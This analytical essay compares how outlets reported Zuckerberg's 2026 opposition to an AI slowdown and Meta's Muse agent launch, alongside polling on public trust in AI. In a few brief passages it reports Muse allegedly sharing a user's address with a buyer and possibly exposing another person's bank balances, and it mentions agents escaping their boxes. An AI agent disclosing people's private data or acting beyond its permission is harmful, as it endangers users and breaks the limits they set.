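Many worried people use AI regularly. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reported that 72 percent of American adults had tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use for personal activities rose from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025. Growth in use may not have been steady, since Annenberg's figures show the share using AI almost every day falling from 22 percent in spring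 2026 to 16 percent that summer.

People who used AI often were less pessimistic about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country. Among heavy users, 29 percent expected it to be bad and 29 percent expected it to be good. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more. Still, heavy users were just as likely as everyone else to expect AI to damage privacy, at 69 percent, and 63 percent of them thought the government had regulated it too little.

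People evidently adopt AI even while distrusting it, contrary to what Zuckerberg assumed in August. They may do so because it saves them time or because their employer expects them to use it. If Muse reached a billion users, many of them might still want someone to restrain Meta.

These polls measure what people think about AI, not how dangerous it is, and most respondents have no special knowledge of the subject. AI experts have tended to be more hopeful. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Experts understand the technology better, but many also earn their living from it.

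The polls are more relevant to Zuckerberg's values than to his forecasts. If he believes in people as much as he said on stage, he has some reason to listen when 77 percent of them want AI companies to slow down or stop. He could answer that people judge their own lives better than they judge a national policy they have barely thought about. The Argument's finding that few voters treated AI as a priority gives that answer some support.

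## How the press reported his stance

Journalists presented the same few statements by Zuckerberg as a case for optimism, a sales pitch, an attempt to help Meta catch up, or a stand against regulation. Most did not quote anyone responding to him.

### Nine reports compared

The reports in the table cover three occasions. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article in Fortune and *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026), from the San Francisco news site SFist, cover his 15 September post on X. Stern's newsletter, The New Things, and Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) draw on an interview. Reuters credits the interview to NBC News, but the quotations match Stern's almost word for word, so it is very probably the conversation she recorded on 18 September.

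The other five cover the keynote. They include *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?* (Newton, 2026), in the newsletter Platformer, and *Meta outlines Muse, AI glasses and VR device updates at Connect 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026), in the trade publication Social Media Today.

| Outlet and author | Date and occasion | Headline | Opening leads with | Context supplied | Critics or experts quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
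| Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez | 16 Sept, X post | "Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown…" | Technology leaders taking sides | OpenAI breaches, Jacob Coxon's resignation | Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang |
| SFist, Barmann | 16 Sept, X post | "You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down…" | Meta's wish to catch up | Amodei's proposal, rogue agents, Meta's layoffs and privacy record | None |
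| The New Things, Stern | 23 Sept, interview | "Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview" | The interview and the new products | The debate over slowing down | Stern questions him herself |
| Associated Press, Huamani and Ortutay | 23 Sept, keynote | "Meta bets big on wearable AI … as Zuckerberg pushes back against AI doom" | Muse and wearable devices | Rivals' calls for a slowdown | None |
| EFE | 24 Sept, keynote | In Spanish: Zuckerberg defends "empowering people" with AI in the face of calls to regulate it | Empowerment as the way to a safe future | Donald Trump and Sam Altman at the UN, Amodei's warnings | None |
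| Social Media Today, Hutchinson | 24 Sept, keynote | "Meta outlines Muse, AI glasses and VR device updates at Connect 2026" | Muse's data security, new partners and devices | Meta's move from the metaverse to AI | None in the opening |
| Platformer, Newton | 24 Sept, keynote | "Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?" | Facebook's failed bots of 2016 | Meta's spending and losses | An entrepreneur, quoted from 2016 |
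| Spyglass, Siegler | 24 Sept, keynote | "The M-pire Strikes Back" | Zuckerberg's ease on stage | Facebook's acquisitions, failed projects and legal settlement | Siegler raises doubts himself |
| Reuters | 26 Sept, interview | "Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown" | His rejection of a joint slowdown | Amodei's supporters, Coxon, the $18 billion settlement | None |

Quiroz-Gutierrez gave the other side the most space, quoting remarks Amodei made at Dreamforce, though Amodei was not responding to Zuckerberg. Amodei said that after an accident at one company, the others should examine their own records rather than attack it, and added, "I'm sure we're not perfect." Zuckerberg could agree with all of that, so the quotation does little to explain why Amodei thought self-examination was not enough.

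### The Associated Press story

The Associated Press ran the headline "Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent as Zuckerberg pushes back against ..." The "as" strictly means only that the launch and his remarks happened at the same time, but a reader could easily take the products to be his answer to AI doom.

Huamani and Ortutay encouraged that reading with a paraphrase. Zuckerberg called Muse "the centerpiece of our vision for what we're building", a remark about Meta's products, but they described Muse as the centrepiece of Meta's "hopeful outlook for the future of AI".

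The first four of the story's 23 paragraphs, less than a fifth of its roughly 1,100 words, contain nearly everything about Zuckerberg's outlook. The rest is almost entirely about Muse and the devices. Eight paragraphs cover the VR Glasses alone, although they did not go on sale until the following spring.

Huamani and Ortutay cover the slowdown dispute in one sentence, in their third paragraph. They write that Zuckerberg had distanced himself from rivals' calls for a coordinated slowdown, but they don't name the rivals or explain what worried them. They put this sentence between two quotations from the keynote, so a reader might think he had discussed the slowdown on stage, though they don't report that he did.

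"Doom" appears only in the headline. The text does not mention extinction, Coxon's resignation or the OpenAI incidents, so readers who missed the previous weeks' news would not learn what doom Zuckerberg was supposedly resisting. It quotes only Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, and includes no reply to Zuckerberg. The only criticism is a remark that some owners of camera glasses had recorded people without permission.

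The deadline explains some of this. Stern published her newsletter at about 5:20 p.m. in California, moments after the keynote ended, and by 5:54 the Detroit television station WDIV had Huamani and Ortutay's story on its website. They had tried the VR Glasses at Meta's headquarters the day before, so they had time to prepare the hardware passages, but they had only about half an hour to find someone to respond to the speech. The Associated Press had also covered the slowdown at length earlier in the month, drawing on outside experts. Its regular readers therefore had the missing context, and the online version of the story linked to two of the earlier ones.

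### How other papers changed the headline

Readers of a reprint were less likely to have that context. WDIV kept Huamani and Ortutay's headline but added a summary that mentioned only the wearable devices and Muse. AsiaOne, in Singapore, also ran the headline unchanged.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reversed the two halves of the headline in its print-style digital edition of 25 September. *Zuckerberg pushes back against AI doom* (2026) puts his opinion before the products, which makes the dispute look like the main news. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta bets big on wearable AI as Zuckerberg pushes back* (2026) shortens the headline, probably to save space, and leaves out the "new AI agent", Muse, which was the product Zuckerberg cared about most. Both papers kept "AI doom", the one phrase in the headline that the article never explains.

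### Optimism against doom

The best evidence for this framing comes from the interview Zuckerberg gave five days before the keynote. Reuters quotes him as saying, "There's a lot of rhetoric that is filled with doom," and reports that he was "quite optimistic" about a very positive future for everyone. He had also used the word "doom" in August, and Knapp's July headline included the phrase "Less Doom". The Associated Press therefore did not invent the contrast, although its story contains no quotation that uses the word.

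According to Reuters, Zuckerberg wanted developers to focus less on catastrophe and more on making sure that AI understands what users want and handles that information discreetly. This would make AI a better assistant, but it would not reassure someone who fears that a system will understand what its users want and still do something else.

Reuters gave useful context by reporting Amodei's proposal, his supporters and Coxon's resignation, but it quoted no one explaining why they were afraid. It also shortened Zuckerberg's best-known answer. In Stern's version, he saw no need for industry-wide coordination "to not necessarily mess this up". Reuters stopped at "coordination", which left out his hint that the industry could mess it up.

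The Reuters report ends with Meta's settlement over harm to young users, which would also require a daily usage limit for teenagers, stronger age checks and more tools for parents. A few paragraphs earlier, it quotes Zuckerberg as saying there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right". Reuters does not connect the two, though the settlement is an obvious test of his claim.

The larger weakness of the framing is that it divides people by how optimistic they are. Amodei expects great medical benefits from AI and still wants to slow it down, so readers who learned only that Zuckerberg was an optimist would not know what the two disagreed about.

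### A bet on a product

Several journalists covered the keynote mainly as business news. Hutchinson opened with data security, partnerships and lighter hardware. The Wall Street Journal's headline, which Parekh cites, was "Mark Zuckerberg Showcases Muse AI Agent Fused With Smartglasses". This focus was reasonable for a product launch, and it avoided treating a few sentences of philosophy as a policy speech. But Zuckerberg had presented wide distribution as the path to a safe future, and readers need to know that to judge why he was selling an agent to everyone.

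Newton was more sceptical. He began by recalling a 2016 conference where Facebook invited businesses such as CNN and 1-800-FLOWERS to build bots for Messenger. By 2018 the company was winding the project down. The head of Messenger went on to develop a cryptocurrency, which also failed, and the company then turned to the metaverse. Newton concluded that there was "more than a little reason to doubt" Zuckerberg's claim that billions of people would use Muse.

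Newton suspected that Meta was promoting such a new product partly because it needed "a story to sell" to investors in a year of heavy spending. The spending makes that motive plausible but doesn't prove it was Zuckerberg's. Newton also found agents tiresome, more like interns than colleagues, because they constantly need new tasks, approvals and supervision. The day before the keynote, Newton (2026) had asked in *Muse is having a moment* whether consumer agents were the future or a mirage. Muse's 10 million downloads by mid-November are some evidence that they aren't a mirage, but people can download an app and then tire of it, as Newton did.

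Newton's argument is about whether Muse will succeed, and a string of commercial failures is only weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. He also thought Meta's shift from the metaverse to AI was almost certainly right, and he was "genuinely impressed" by the VR Glasses.

Heer offered a different commercial explanation, taken from Jeremy Stern's profile of Zuckerberg in the magazine Colossus. Competitors and investors had told Stern anonymously that Zuckerberg sees AI as useful technology, not a god. In this account, if AI models become cheap and interchangeable, the profits will go to companies that, like Meta, already have billions of users. If they don't, Meta only has to stay within six months of the leaders. Heer, who finds Meta "fundamentally repulsive", thought this explained why the company keeps going.

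The theory fits the keynote, which was full of restaurant bookings and groceries, better than it fits the August essay, where Zuckerberg wrote about a single superintelligence that could dominate everyone. Its sources are also anonymous, and some of them compete with him.

### Siegler's favourable verdict

Siegler liked the speech more than the other commentators did. He had never seen Zuckerberg so comfortable on stage, and took this as a sign that Meta was recovering after "a decade in the wilderness" of encrypted messaging, cryptocurrency and the metaverse. He compared the speech's confidence with that of a 2010 keynote, after which he wrote that Facebook seemed to have taken control of the internet.

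Siegler's best point is about Zuckerberg's empowerment claim, which Zuckerberg had been making for years and which Siegler wrote had always felt "a bit hollow, until now". Siegler doubted that AI tools for making low-quality pictures and posts had helped anyone much, but he could easily see how an agent that runs errands would. Meta finally had a product that might deliver some of that empowerment, which is a good reason to take the claim more seriously than in earlier years.

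Siegler also addressed the case against Meta. He wrote that its social products had hurt many people, "perhaps millions", that widespread distrust was a big problem for Muse, and that nobody could be sure for several years whether the spending would pay off. He didn't expect the iPhone to fade into the background soon, though Zuckerberg hopes it will.

Siegler and Newton noticed that Zuckerberg hardly mentioned Facebook or Instagram. Siegler thought the company had moved on from them, while Newton thought it was avoiding the subject of the lawsuits and public anger over its main business.

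Siegler gave much less attention to AI risk. He mentioned Zuckerberg's "sticking it to the Doomers" in a parenthesis, with a link and no argument. His praise for Zuckerberg's ease on stage and Muse's usefulness does little to support the company's optimism about safety, because neither is much evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence.

### SFist and the company that was catching up

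Barmann, writing a week before the keynote, thought Zuckerberg's motive was plain: Meta was behind in the AI race and didn't want anything to stop it catching up. He read the post on X as a plug for Muse.

Barmann had some good evidence. Meta was behind in September, it had launched Muse a week earlier, and Zuckerberg used the post to praise the product's security. Barmann also asked what happens when agents get too smart and escape their "boxes", which is a sound objection to the idea that customers will keep AI safe. His most useful questions were where Meta fits in Zuckerberg's "balance of power" and who determines that balance.

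Other parts of the article are weaker. Barmann argued that Zuckerberg was the wrong person to ask for trust because he had presided over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The scandal is a reason to want outside checks on Meta, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg's reasoning about incentives is wrong. Barmann also wrote that Zuckerberg suggested only benevolent AIs would win, but the post made the narrower claim that companies have reasons to improve alignment. Barmann used Zuckerberg's best example, Meta's decision to hold Muse back for months, only to set up a joke.

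Barmann jokingly predicted that "something truly awful" would come out about Muse "any day now". Twelve days later, Constantin (2026) reported the complaint about the keyboard sale in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. Meta responded that Muse usually asks for permission. A stranger arriving at someone's home is serious, but "truly awful" better describes what Meta's employees were reporting by November, when one feared Muse had shown him another person's bank balances. Barmann deserves some credit for the forecast, though it was a fairly safe one about any new agent with access to people's accounts.

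Being behind also doesn't fully explain Zuckerberg's opposition, since some kinds of slowdown would have helped Meta catch up.

### Resistance to regulation

Spanish-language readers were more likely to see the speech as part of an argument about regulation. A story by EFE, the Spanish news agency, contrasted Zuckerberg's defence of empowerment with "calls to regulate" AI. The day before the keynote, Trump had told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to regulate AI, while Altman had asked the UN Security Council for more international cooperation.

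EFE's report gave readers a better sense than the Associated Press story did of why the speech mattered that week. But none of the keynote lines it quoted showed Zuckerberg opposing regulation. He had called for "the right checks and balances", which could include laws. EFE left out the stronger evidence of his opposition, which was his August essay opposing any policy that would slow American releases and Meta's spending against candidates who favour regulation.

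It also noted that Zuckerberg used the word "superintelligence" a day after Trump adopted it. Zuckerberg had already published an essay on personal superintelligence in July 2025, so the timing may not mean he was following the president.

As with the Associated Press story, editors changed the headline. Plano Informativo, in Mexico, cut the half about regulation, leaving only a defence of empowering people. ABC Color, in Paraguay, instead added to EFE's *Zuckerberg apuesta por “empoderar a las personas” con IA* (2026) that demands for regulation were growing. In Guatemala, Prensa Libre's *Superinteligencia y lentes inteligentes* (2026) described him as defending the development of AI, although hardly anyone had proposed ending it. Sánchez Fajardo's headline in Argentina's La Nación was closer to Zuckerberg's argument, because it presented the speech as about who should control AI.

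### Was "pushes back against AI doom" fair?

"Pushing back" is a fair description of Zuckerberg's campaign since July. He had complained about talk of doom in writing and in an interview, and he opened the keynote by contrasting Meta's optimism with other views in the industry.

"Pushes back" is a poorer summary of the speech because it suggests that Zuckerberg gave reasons to think a catastrophe was unlikely. He gave none in the remarks that reporters quoted. He said what Meta believed and warned against leaving superintelligence in a few hands. That warning assumes AI could be very dangerous under the wrong owners, so he was partly offering a different account of the danger.

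The phrase "AI doom" also makes his opponents sound more alike than they were. Coxon feared that everyone could die by the end of the decade, while Amodei wanted a year or two of extra safety work. Headlines about Zuckerberg's other statements from Kitson (2026), *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, and Reuters also used "push back", but they were more exact because they named the proposal he had rejected. For the keynote, "Zuckerberg says spreading AI widely will make it safer" would have been about as short and would have given readers a claim they could agree or disagree with.

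### Was concern growing?

Kitson wrote of "growing calls" to pause or slow AI. Reuters wrote that the debate had intensified as researchers and industry leaders raised concerns. Such claims need evidence that more people were worried than before, or that they were saying so more urgently.

Quiroz-Gutierrez came closest to supporting the claim that concern was growing. He described the OpenAI breaches in the summer, then Coxon's warning and the momentum for regulation that followed, so readers could see events building up. Reuters named Amodei, three prominent supporters and Coxon, which is good evidence that people at the top of the industry were concerned, but doesn't show that concern had grown, because there was no earlier comparison. The claim was still true of AI companies and politicians, given July's letter from AI company employees and the bills that members of Congress promised after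 Coxon resigned.

EFE's story gave less support to ABC Color's headline about growing demands for regulation. Altman had asked for international cooperation, which is not necessarily regulation, and the story mentioned Amodei only for his warning of existential risk.

Journalists could also mistake a change in their own conversations for a change in everyone's. The subheading of a 10 September column by Newton described existential risk as "suddenly all anyone is talking about". That was probably true of the people he talks to in Silicon Valley. The Associated Press, Reuters, EFE and Fortune cited no polls in these stories. Polls showed that the wider public had been uneasy for years, with only mixed signs that unease had grown after the summer.
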